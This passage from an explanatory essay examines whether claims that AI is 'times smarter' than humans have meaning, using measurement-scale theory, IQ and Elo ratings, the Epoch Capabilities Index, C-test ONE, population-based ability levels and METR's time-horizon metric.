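Deep learning, which came after Moravec wrote, is a better example. Dettmers points out that good ideas from the 1990s were unworkable on that decade's slow computers but led to rapid progress once researchers had graphics chips. He also says that Kurzweil expects software to arrive later than hardware because people can develop this kind of software only on computers fast enough to run it.

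If that is right, Blue Gene/L's failure to produce an artificial mind is weaker evidence than it looks. Very few AI researchers could use such a machine, and Bostrom had allowed up to ten years between the first computer that was powerful enough and one that researchers could experiment on. Moravec had also pointed out that nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to creating one artificial person when human beings were plentiful and cheap.

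If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the defenders' argument supports the modest conclusion that a laboratory with that much computing power, and memory to match, has sufficient hardware for a machine as capable as a person. A laboratory with less might still succeed, because there may be more efficient ways to do a task than the brain's, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person with a tiny fraction of the brain's hardware.

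A machine might match the brain with less computing power, but how much less depends on how efficient the brain is. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, a computer with far less computing power than the brain actually has could not do everything a person does, and the hardware condition would be strict. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

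In either case, the argument is about matching one person. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for that, then 10^19 FLOP/s is enough for the ordinary thinking of 10,000 people. A mind better than any human's may need far less than that, or far more. We can't estimate its needs the way we estimate the human brain's computing power, because every method for doing so starts from an existing brain, and no brain of that kind exists.

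## Checking whether a scale allows "times smarter"

Every claim of "times smarter" involves dividing one measurement by another. Such a division makes sense for computing power, which has a true zero, so one machine can have 10,000 times as much of it as another, but computing power is not intelligence. IQ scores, chess ratings and indexes of AI capability seem closer to measuring intelligence because they record how well people or machines perform, but dividing one of these scores by another usually gives a meaningless number.

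### What each kind of scale permits

The usual classification of scales came out of an argument about loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and ended as divided as it began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement. He distinguished them by which changes someone could make to the numbers without invalidating the scale.

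An ordinal scale gives only rank order. The hardness scale for minerals runs from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, and a harder mineral scratches a softer one. Any other ten increasing numbers would rank the minerals equally well, so diamond's score of 10 does not mean it is ten times as hard as talc.

On an interval scale, people can also compare differences, but the zero is arbitrary. The permitted changes have the form

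new value = a × old value + b,

where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero. Nobody may add anything to the values, and the only permitted change is to the size of the unit, as from inches to centimetres.

A claim about a ratio is meaningful if it stays true after every permitted change of scale. "20°C is twice as hot as 10°C" fails this test, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. A claim about differences does stay true. Warming a room by 20°C is twice the change of warming it by 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the two changes are 36 and 18 degrees. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so its ratios are meaningful. On that scale 20°C and 10°C are about 293 and 283, so 20°C is only 3.5 per cent hotter than 10°C.

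Stevens thought that intelligence tests produced ordinal scales intended to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the people psychologists compare all have a great deal of it and differ by relatively little. That is reasonable for comparing people with each other, but a claim that something is 10,000 times smarter requires a defined zero. Stevens also gave a quick way to check a scale. If adding a constant to every score does no harm, it is not a ratio scale.

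### How an IQ score is made

IQ, short for "intelligence quotient", used to be an actual quotient. Early testers divided a child's mental age, meaning the age at which an average child does equally well, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200, meaning that her mental age was twice her real age. The formula makes no sense for adults, since an average 80-year-old does not perform twice as well as an average 40-year-old. Many of the recorded scores above 200 come from this method.

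Modern test makers calculate IQ from rank. They give the test to a large sample of people and find what share of the sample each person outscores. They use a normal curve (the bell curve) to convert that share into a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations (a measure of spread). They then set the average to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. Someone who outscores 97.7 per cent of the sample is two standard deviations above average and so has an IQ of 130.

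IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by convention. If they used 500 and 100 instead, people with IQs of 100 and 200 would score 500 and 1,167, a ratio of 2.3. If the average were 0, the first person would score 0, and no multiple of that would equal the second person's score. The ratio between two scores depends on the convention, so an IQ of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 100.

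In the forum thread *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, commenters argue at length over what the historian Richard Carrier meant by people "ten times smarter than people like me". One insisted that multiplying IQs is fine because an IQ of 0 means no intellect at all. Another answered that it only means 6.66 standard deviations below average. On the normal curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that low, and the way the scale is constructed doesn't imply that such a person would have no intelligence.

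Two commenters suggested multiplying something other than the IQ score. One proposed rarity, so that someone ten times smarter belongs to a group one-tenth the size. The other preferred the logarithm of the odds. Someone who beats 90 per cent of people has an IQ of about 119.2. Ten times smarter by rarity is the top 1 per cent, an IQ of about 135. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by ten turns 9 to 1 into 9^10 to 1, or one person in about 3.5 billion, an IQ of about 193. Multiplying the score itself by ten gives about 1,192.

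Under the rarity rule, a person needs an IQ of only about 158 to be "10,000 times smarter than average." One person in two is above average, so 10,000 times rarer is one in 20,000, and about 400,000 people alive today would already qualify as superintelligent. The other rule uses the logarithm of the odds. The average person's odds are 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so nobody could be any number of times smarter than the average person.

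The IQ scale also runs out of people. One person in eight billion is 6.33 standard deviations above average, so the highest-ranking person alive would have an IQ of

100 + 15 × 6.33 ≈ 195.

Above that, the human norm does not define a score. The 10,000 on Son's chart is 660 standard deviations above average, which does not correspond to any rank a person could hold. In practice, the norm stops at a much lower score. The publisher of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test, normed its fourth edition on 2,200 people and reports no score above 160. A machine that outscored every human would rank first, but its IQ could not measure how far ahead it was.

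Even the differences between IQ scores are set by convention. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test makers fit the ranks to a normal curve.

A commenter in the Carrier thread defended the curve by arguing that if many small, independent causes add up to make a person intelligent, the central limit theorem predicts a bell shape. But the causes might multiply instead of adding. Then every 15 points of IQ would multiply the underlying quantity by the same factor, much as every 10 decibels multiplies the power of a sound by ten. "Times smarter" would have a meaning in that case, though nobody knows the factor. The distribution of scores cannot show whether the causes add or multiply, since test makers impose its shape.

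### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players, at least predict something. If A and B are the ratings of two players, the first player's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so odds of 10,000 to 1 take a lead of 1,600 points.

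A player rated 2,800, near the top of world chess, leads a casual player rated 1,200 by 1,600 points, and the ratio of their ratings is 2.33. If every federation added 1,000 points to every rating, the Elo formula would make the same predictions, but the ratio would fall to 3,800 ÷ 2,200, or 1.73. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would raise the ratio to 9. The ratio fails Stevens's test because it changes with these shifts, while the gap passes because it stays at 1,600 points.

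Elo ratings can be converted to a ratio scale. Raising 10 to the power of a player's rating divided by 400 gives the player's Bradley–Terry strength, and one player's odds of beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A player who always loses would have a strength of zero. Adding a constant to every Elo rating multiplies every strength by the same factor, so the ratios don't change. It is therefore correct to say that the grandmaster has 10,000 times the casual player's strength, as long as "strength" means odds of winning at chess. Since both players are human, a ratio of 10,000 seems less suitable as a threshold for superintelligence.

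The odds also depend on the rules of the contest. Suppose one player has 2 to 1 odds of winning each game, and a match continues until somebody is 14 games ahead. That player's odds of winning the match are then 2^14 to 1, or 16,384 to 1, although neither player's skill has changed. Real sports differ in the same way. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the stronger player wins a tennis match more reliably than the stronger team wins a football match.

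Outside games, it is even less clear that winning odds measure ability. A sprinter who is slightly faster than a rival may win almost every race. If one AI model writes better code than another in 999 comparisons out of 1,000, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but its code may be only a little better each time. Even in chess, few people would conclude that engines are infinitely good, although they now beat humans so reliably that the odds may have no practical limit. Engines win this consistently partly because they avoid the clear mistakes that humans eventually make.

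### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A test score depends on how hard the questions are. If two pupils both answer 20 questions correctly but one had harder questions, that pupil did better. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for educational testing, accounts for this by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. PIRLS's *Scaling Achievement Data* describes the use of IRT in an international study of children's reading, where each child answers only some of the questions but all the children get scores on one scale.

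A common version of IRT gives the chance of a correct answer as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The slope controls how sharply the question separates people just above its difficulty from people just below. Apart from the slope, the formula is the same as Elo's, with the question as the opponent. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula's predictions match a table of who solved what as closely as possible.

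*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI, treating models as pupils and benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) as questions. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark hard enough for today's best models distinguishes poorly between old models, which all score about zero. The ECI solves this problem by combining many benchmarks.

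Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on that scale should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so it separates models well only when they are near its difficulty.

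GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has an ECI of 125.8. Epoch first scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Because 167 ÷ 125.8 is 1.33, a careless reader could conclude that AI had become 33 per cent smarter in three and a half years. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, and that a new statistical method moved Astra's score to 169. The same calculation with 174 gives 38 per cent. *AI #195* (Zvi) reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since matched Fable on the index.

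These percentages are meaningless because IRT uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying them all by ten if the slopes are divided by ten. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a scale, and they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to zero. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient numbers. Astra's 167 on Epoch's scale becomes about 3.4 on Ho and colleagues' scale, using GPT-4 and GPT-5 to convert between them.

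| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Apparent multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI as published in September 2026 | 125.8 | 167 | 1.33 |
| Ho and colleagues' scale | 1.60 | About 3.4 | 2.1 |
| ECI minus 100 | 25.8 | 67 | 2.6 |
| ECI minus 125.8 | 0 | 41.2 | Undefined |

All four rows describe the same two models and predict the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns that absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own.

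Epoch AI does claim that differences on the ECI are comparable, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra is about 70 per cent of the 24.2-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that percentage stays the same if the scale's zero or unit changes. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. When it launched the ECI, a five-point rise roughly matched a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. At that rate, the 41.2 points from GPT-4 to Astra would be about eight doublings, or a factor of about 300.

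Comparisons of differences depend on the shape of the curve in the formula. On any one benchmark, the curve treats a rise from 50 to 73 per cent as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88 to 95 per cent. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* notes that if each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, the data determine only the order of the models. It concedes that choosing another curve would change the details more than the broad trend, and presents the benchmarks as a bigger concern. Those released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and many test the kind of reasoning that newer models are built for. Part of the faster rise in the ECI since 2024 may therefore come from the choice of tests.

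A claim that one model is more capable than another only requires a scale that puts them in order. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch's new method gives a 72 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that figure, as long as the order stayed the same. But a claim about superintelligence also requires placing humans on the scale, and they don't fit it well. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse, so a single index cannot reproduce both patterns.

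### Whether abilities are quantities at all

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has a deeper objection. Since the 1990s he has argued that psychologists have not shown that mental abilities are quantities. Suppose Ann solves harder problems than Ben, and Ben solves harder problems than Carla. We can rank them, but there may be no fact about how Ann's lead over Ben compares in size with Ben's lead over Carla. There is always such a fact about heights, because lengths add up, and anyone can compare the gaps by laying rods end to end.

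Michell says that psychologists should test whether an ability has this additive structure before they build instruments to measure it, and that they usually skip this test. A formula such as the one in IRT will produce a number for each person whether or not the ability is a quantity, so the numbers are not evidence that it is one. He partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals by a rule, a definition broad enough to include almost any scoring system.

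Michell does not require psychologists to physically add minds together. Stevens had already pointed out that even weight can be measured without physical addition, because someone with three suitable balances could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two in the same pan. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out conditions under which order alone can show that an attribute is a quantity. If ability and difficulty combine by simple addition, the order of success rates across many people and questions must follow certain patterns, which researchers can check for.

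Supporters of Rasch measurement say that this gives psychology a way to answer Michell. The method comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who proposed in 1960 that the odds of a correct answer are

odds = ability ÷ difficulty.

A person with ability 6 has odds of 3 to 1 of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2, and a person with ability 12 has odds of 6 to 1. The second person has twice the first person's odds on every question, so "twice the ability" has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on which questions the tester uses. Unlike an IQ norm, the model can be wrong, because the odds may not double on real questions.

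Michell replies that the Rasch model gets its quantities from people's inconsistency. If each person solved every question below a certain difficulty and none above it, their answers would rank them but give no odds from which to calculate how far apart they are. He argues that it would be odd if removing the error from a measurement destroyed it. A Rasch supporter can reply that chance is a real part of how people perform, but the model then measures performance, and the ability behind it could still be merely ordered.

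The ECI cannot use the Rasch defence anyway, because its benchmarks have different slopes. According to its formula, the 41.2 points between GPT-4 and Astra multiply the odds of success by

e^(0.08 × 41.2) ≈ 27 on WeirdML, and
e^(0.21 × 41.2) ≈ 5,700 on ARC-AGI.

Both figures are rough because Epoch rounds the slopes, but they are far enough apart to rule out a single multiple. Someone could try to build a Rasch scale for AI from benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. Its multiples would still compare only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and a model with 10,000 times the odds on a maths test is not necessarily 10,000 times better at mathematics.

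The history of temperature gives some reason to hope that intelligence could one day have a scale that allows "times smarter". People could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers, and thermometers came before a theory of heat that explained why there is an absolute zero. Intelligence has no comparable theory yet. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues that researchers can agree on reference points and units for intelligence, and claims to have ratio scales based on how many of the world's people can do a task.

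## Building a scale with a true zero or a human unit

Several groups have tried to build a scale on which "times smarter" would have a meaning. Some derive a zero from the theory of computation, without testing anyone. Others base their unit on people, using an hour of skilled work or the share of humanity that can do a task.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the definition into a formula:

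Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

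The term 2^(−K) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Some weighting of this kind is needed because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who has seen the sun rise every morning could bet that it always rises, or that it rises until next Tuesday and then stops. The second world takes a longer program and so has a lower weight, which means an agent that bets on the first scores higher overall.

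The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described a few years earlier. At each step AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, nevertheless treat AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence, with AGI and ASI at earlier points.

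A scale with an endpoint limits how large a multiple can be. The weights sum to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. If a human scores 0.1, even AIXI is at most ten times as intelligent as a human. A machine could be 10,000 times as intelligent only if a human scored below 0.0001, which is hard to believe because the measure weights easy environments so heavily. Hernández-Orallo (2026) similarly complains in *Artificiality's First Exam* that simple and uninteresting environments dominate the score.

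The score also cannot be computed, because K cannot be. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some environment, somebody would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually finish. Researchers can only approximate the measure, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2013 by sampling short programs in a tiny programming language and testing simple learning agents in the environments those programs defined.

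A more serious problem for ratios is the choice of programming language, or "reference machine". A program that is short in one language may be long in another. The difference is at most the length of a translator between the two, which hardly matters for a long program. But a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Changing the machine does not multiply all the scores by the same factor, so although universal intelligence has a zero, its ratios fail Stevens's test unless everybody first agrees on a machine.

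### C-test ONE

Hernández-Orallo's test, C-test ONE, replaces K with a computable quantity and the arbitrary reference machine with a language model trained on human writing. For each item, the test-taker sees the start of a sequence and has to give the next terms. One sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, 3 stars, salty, wednesday" and cycles through the three levels of Michelin stars, the five basic tastes and the days of the week.

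The difficulty of an item is its Kt, a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s:

Kt = length of the description in bits + log2(steps needed to run it),

for whichever description of the answer makes the total smallest. The formula comes from a search. Suppose that somebody tries out possible rules in order of length, and the right one is 40 bits long. There are about 2^40 candidates of that length. If each takes 1,024 steps to test, the search can take 2^40 × 2^10 = 2^50 steps, and the logarithm of that is 50 bits. Each further bit doubles the search.

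The lengths come from the language model's probabilities. If the model gives a phrase a one-in-eight chance of coming next, the phrase takes 3 bits, because 2^3 is 8. Familiar phrases take fewer bits, and fewer still once the model is given the start of the sequence, so a hint only needs bits for what the visible terms don't already suggest. The steps are the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generates while working out the answer.

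The Michelin item gave the reference model 13 terms, four of them tastes. Without a hint, the model continued the stars and days correctly but went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. With the hint "5 basic tastes", it got the next 20 terms right. The hint counts for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens the model wrote add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. The twelve models that later took the test got this item right on 14 of 36 attempts, and their most common mistake was also to go back to "sweet".

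A pipeline of language models produced the items. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invented rules on themes such as snooker or chess openings, and wrote out the sequence for each. The pipeline then applied three filters:

- Gemini had to reproduce the sequence from the rule alone, in a fresh session. Of 151 items, 107 passed.
- No rival rule could explain the visible terms about as cheaply and then continue differently. After "a, b, b, c, c", for example, the next letter could be c (the nth letter appears n times) or d (one a, then two of each letter). The pipeline shows more terms until every rival is clearly more expensive, and drops the item if that never happens. This left 71.
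- The reference model, a small open model called Qwen3-14B, had to produce the continuation from the visible terms and some description of the rule, or from the terms alone. This left 51.

A weak examiner can set hard questions in this way because it starts with the rule. For the snooker sequence, Qwen3-14B only has to follow instructions, not discover the rule. The rule multiplies the term's number by the value of a ball, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the term's number, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. The item has a difficulty of 303 bits, and all twelve models failed it on every attempt.

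The twelve models ranged from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 down to two small open models. Each saw every item three times and had to give the next five terms. Success fell as Kt rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (−1 would mean that success fell with every rise in Kt). The six strongest models answered 98 per cent of attempts correctly on items below 50 bits, 65 per cent between 100 and 150, and 19 per cent above 190. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten models that Epoch also rates, ability had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

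These correlations support Kt as a way to order items by difficulty, though simpler measures do nearly as well. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule correlates with success at −0.68, and leaving the time term out of Kt changes its correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. Some items are faulty. One uses the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers but shows only Fibonacci numbers below 10, so a solver cannot know that only the last digit counts. Removing the faulty items that Hernández-Orallo found strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

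The test is useful for measuring superintelligence mainly because it can include items too hard for today's best models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest ability. Its fitted success rate falls to one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits, which leaves a wide range for measuring better models. But only ten items lie in that range. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Two of the ten also seem to be easier than their Kt indicates, because Qwen3-14B needed a description that spelled out whole lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, which the strongest models could simply recognise.

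Some rules would be far harder than their Kt suggests. A cryptographic hash is a function designed to be easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. A sequence made from one can be described in one line, but its terms reveal nothing about the rule. The pipeline excludes such items only because Qwen3-14B cannot calculate a hash unaided.

### What 10,000 times means in bits

Bits look like an ideal unit because they have a zero and no upper limit. Hernández-Orallo describes them as a ratio scale and checked the claim in an appendix, though it was not one of the study's research questions. If he is right, changing the reference model should only change the size of the unit, so he measured the twelve models' abilities with two other reference models. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large under the smaller Qwen3-8B as under Qwen3-14B, and about the same under Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.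 The straight lines relating each pair of scales passed within 7 bits of zero, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

That is encouraging, but the result depends heavily on two very weak models with abilities near zero. Without them, the lines are still compatible with a shared zero, but with much more uncertainty.

The three reference models also all count steps in tokens, so the check could not test that convention. GPT-5.6 Sol's curve crosses two-thirds success at 129 bits and one third at 190, which puts its ability at about 160. The same calculation gives about 87 for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol has 1.8 times the ability of Haiku when steps are counted in tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters does roughly 28 billion FLOPs per token, so counting FLOPs instead would add about 35 bits to every item and every ability. The two abilities would then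 be 195 and 122, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. The scale has no fixed zero, because tokens and FLOPs are both sensible units of time and switching between them shifts every score.

Even with tokens as the agreed unit, there are two multiples to choose from, because bits are logarithms. Ten thousand times the search effort is

log2(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits,

less than a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. A model that could handle searches 10,000 times as long would score about 173 where GPT-5.6 Sol scores 160, and it would still fail the snooker item nearly every time. The gap between Haiku and GPT-5.6 Sol is already 73 bits, or a factor of about 10^22 in search effort.

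Someone could instead multiply the bits. Twice GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 320 bits, which corresponds to about 10^48 times the search effort. Ten thousand times its ability is 1.6 million bits, and the matching search would take a number of steps with nearly half a million digits. "10,000 times smarter" is therefore a modest improvement if the speaker multiplies the effort, but something no physical computer could reach by search if the speaker multiplies the logarithm of the effort.

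Hernández-Orallo tested only language models, and no human has taken the test, so neither version compares a machine with a human. The sequences are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, so a person's score would depend heavily on where she grew up. Until people take it, C-test ONE can support claims about how far one model is ahead of another, but not claims about multiples of human ability.

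### Levels set by the world's population

Romero and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, put people at the centre of the scale. They set the level of a task by the share p of the world's population that would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(p).

With a base B of 10, a task that everybody can do is at level 0, one that a tenth of humanity can do is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can do is at level 2. Each ability has its own levels. The team took the abilities from ADeLe, a set of 18 scales that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, which includes logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model follows written guidelines to rate how much of each ability a test question requires, from 0 to 5 or more.

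Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate what share of all people would answer a question correctly. In one case, 19 per cent of the 15-year-olds in an international school study could calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The researchers gave a model the question, the result and a description of the pupils, and asked it to estimate the figure for all people, allowing for differences in age and schooling, forgetting, and mental decline.

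The researchers could not check the models' answers for the whole world, so they tested the models on a smaller version of the task. They gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who had taken the same test. On a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

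On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates correlated with the true results at 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's own results correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment made the estimates worse. The researchers expect better models to close the gap. But TIMSS is more like the real task than ICAR, because it compares pupils from many countries, while about three-quarters of ICAR's main sample lived in the United States. An estimate for all of humanity also has to cover toddlers, people with dementia and adults who never went to school, none of whom appear in a school test.

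The estimates suggest that ADeLe's levels are not equally far apart. Its creators had assumed a base of about 10 for every ability. The fitted base was about 32 for volume, which measures how long a task takes, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. If those bases hold at every level, about one person in a million can do a level-4 task on the volume scale, but one in 680 can do a level-4 task on the knowledge scale. With a base near 1, the share of people who can do a comprehension task barely changes with its level. For social reasoning, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were few difficult items.

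In theory, changing the base doesn't change the ratios between levels, because it multiplies every level by the same factor. The ratios do depend on where the scale starts. ADeLe's original rule of thumb added half a level to everything, which puts tasks that a tenth and a hundredth of people can do at levels 1.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 1.67. The newer formula puts them at levels 1 and 2, a ratio of 2.

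For superintelligence the scale has a worse problem. When no human can do a task, p is 0 and the formula gives infinity. The hardest task with a finite level is one that a single person out of eight billion can do, and in base 10 that is

−log10(1 ÷ 8,000,000,000) ≈ 9.9.

A task that half of humanity can do is at level 0.30. A machine that can do what only the most gifted person alive can do is therefore about 33 times the median human, whatever the base of the logarithm. That is the largest finite multiple possible, and a machine that can do slightly more is infinitely far ahead. The scale could still be useful for showing which abilities of an AI system are common among people and which are rare, but not for distinguishing a machine just above the best human from one far above all of them.

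### METR's time horizon

An hour of human work is a more familiar unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on tasks that took from a few seconds to many hours, mostly in software. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope).

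When the task length equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. Task length always means the time a person takes, though the model may finish in minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 17 |
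| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 270 |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. It also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The best models are now beyond the range METR can measure well, so the scale currently gives only a lower limit for them.

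The rate of growth depends on the starting year. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year; at the last, it grows about 17-fold. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires an 80 per cent success rate.

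Minutes have a true zero, so a 10-hour horizon is ten times a 1-hour horizon. But that doesn't necessarily make the model ten times as intelligent. Copying out a long list of names by hand can take ten hours, and proving a theorem can take one, but the copying doesn't need ten times the intelligence. METR's longer tasks do tend to be harder, or the curve would not fit, but they are longer for many reasons, including having more steps.

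A longer horizon may mostly reflect fewer mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a model in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If so, a system with a 1-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each hour, and a chance of 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent, of getting through ten. To raise its horizon to ten hours, it has to get through each hour with a probability of

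0.5^(1/10) ≈ 93 per cent.

Going from 50 to 93 per cent an hour makes the system far more useful, since an employer can hand over a day's work instead of an hour's. But the system could improve this much without learning to do any step that was previously too hard for it.

The unit also depends on which humans METR times. Kwa, West and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who regularly maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours would thus take a maintainer between 53 minutes and a little over three hours. If this gap is the same for all tasks, it doesn't affect ratios between models, but it still affects any comparison with "a human". Romero and colleagues welcome the time horizon as a unit that people can relate to, but they also criticize it for relying on a very specific sample of humans.

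Expressing a model's time horizon as a multiple of a human's also requires a horizon for the human, and it is unclear what that would be. Skilled people regularly finish projects that take a year, or about 2,000 working hours. By that standard, a model with a 16-hour horizon has less than a hundredth of the human horizon, though it may know more than any person and write code much faster. If the human horizon is instead the hour or two a person might work before making a serious mistake, the same model is already well above the human level.

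Multiples of 10,000 are easier to picture when the starting point is a machine. Ten thousand times GPT-4's horizon is 583 hours, or between three and four months of full-time work. A system that completed half of all projects of that length would change the software industry, but many human professionals already perform at that level.

METR would run out of people to time on tasks much longer than that. Timing someone on a 10,000-hour task would mean paying them for five years. A forty-year career has about 80,000 working hours, so anything longer would need a team, whose hours can't be treated as one person's. A problem that no human can solve has no human working time, so METR could not place it on the scale even if a machine solved it.

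## Checking whether one number can stand for general intelligence

METR's time horizon mostly measures performance on software work, and C-test ONE measures how well a model continues sequences. "10,000 times smarter" is a claim about intelligence as a whole, so it needs one number that covers writing, planning, seeing, remembering and every other kind of thinking. Psychologists have looked for such a number in people for more than a century, and since 2023 researchers have used the same statistics to look for one in AI models.

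### The general factor in people

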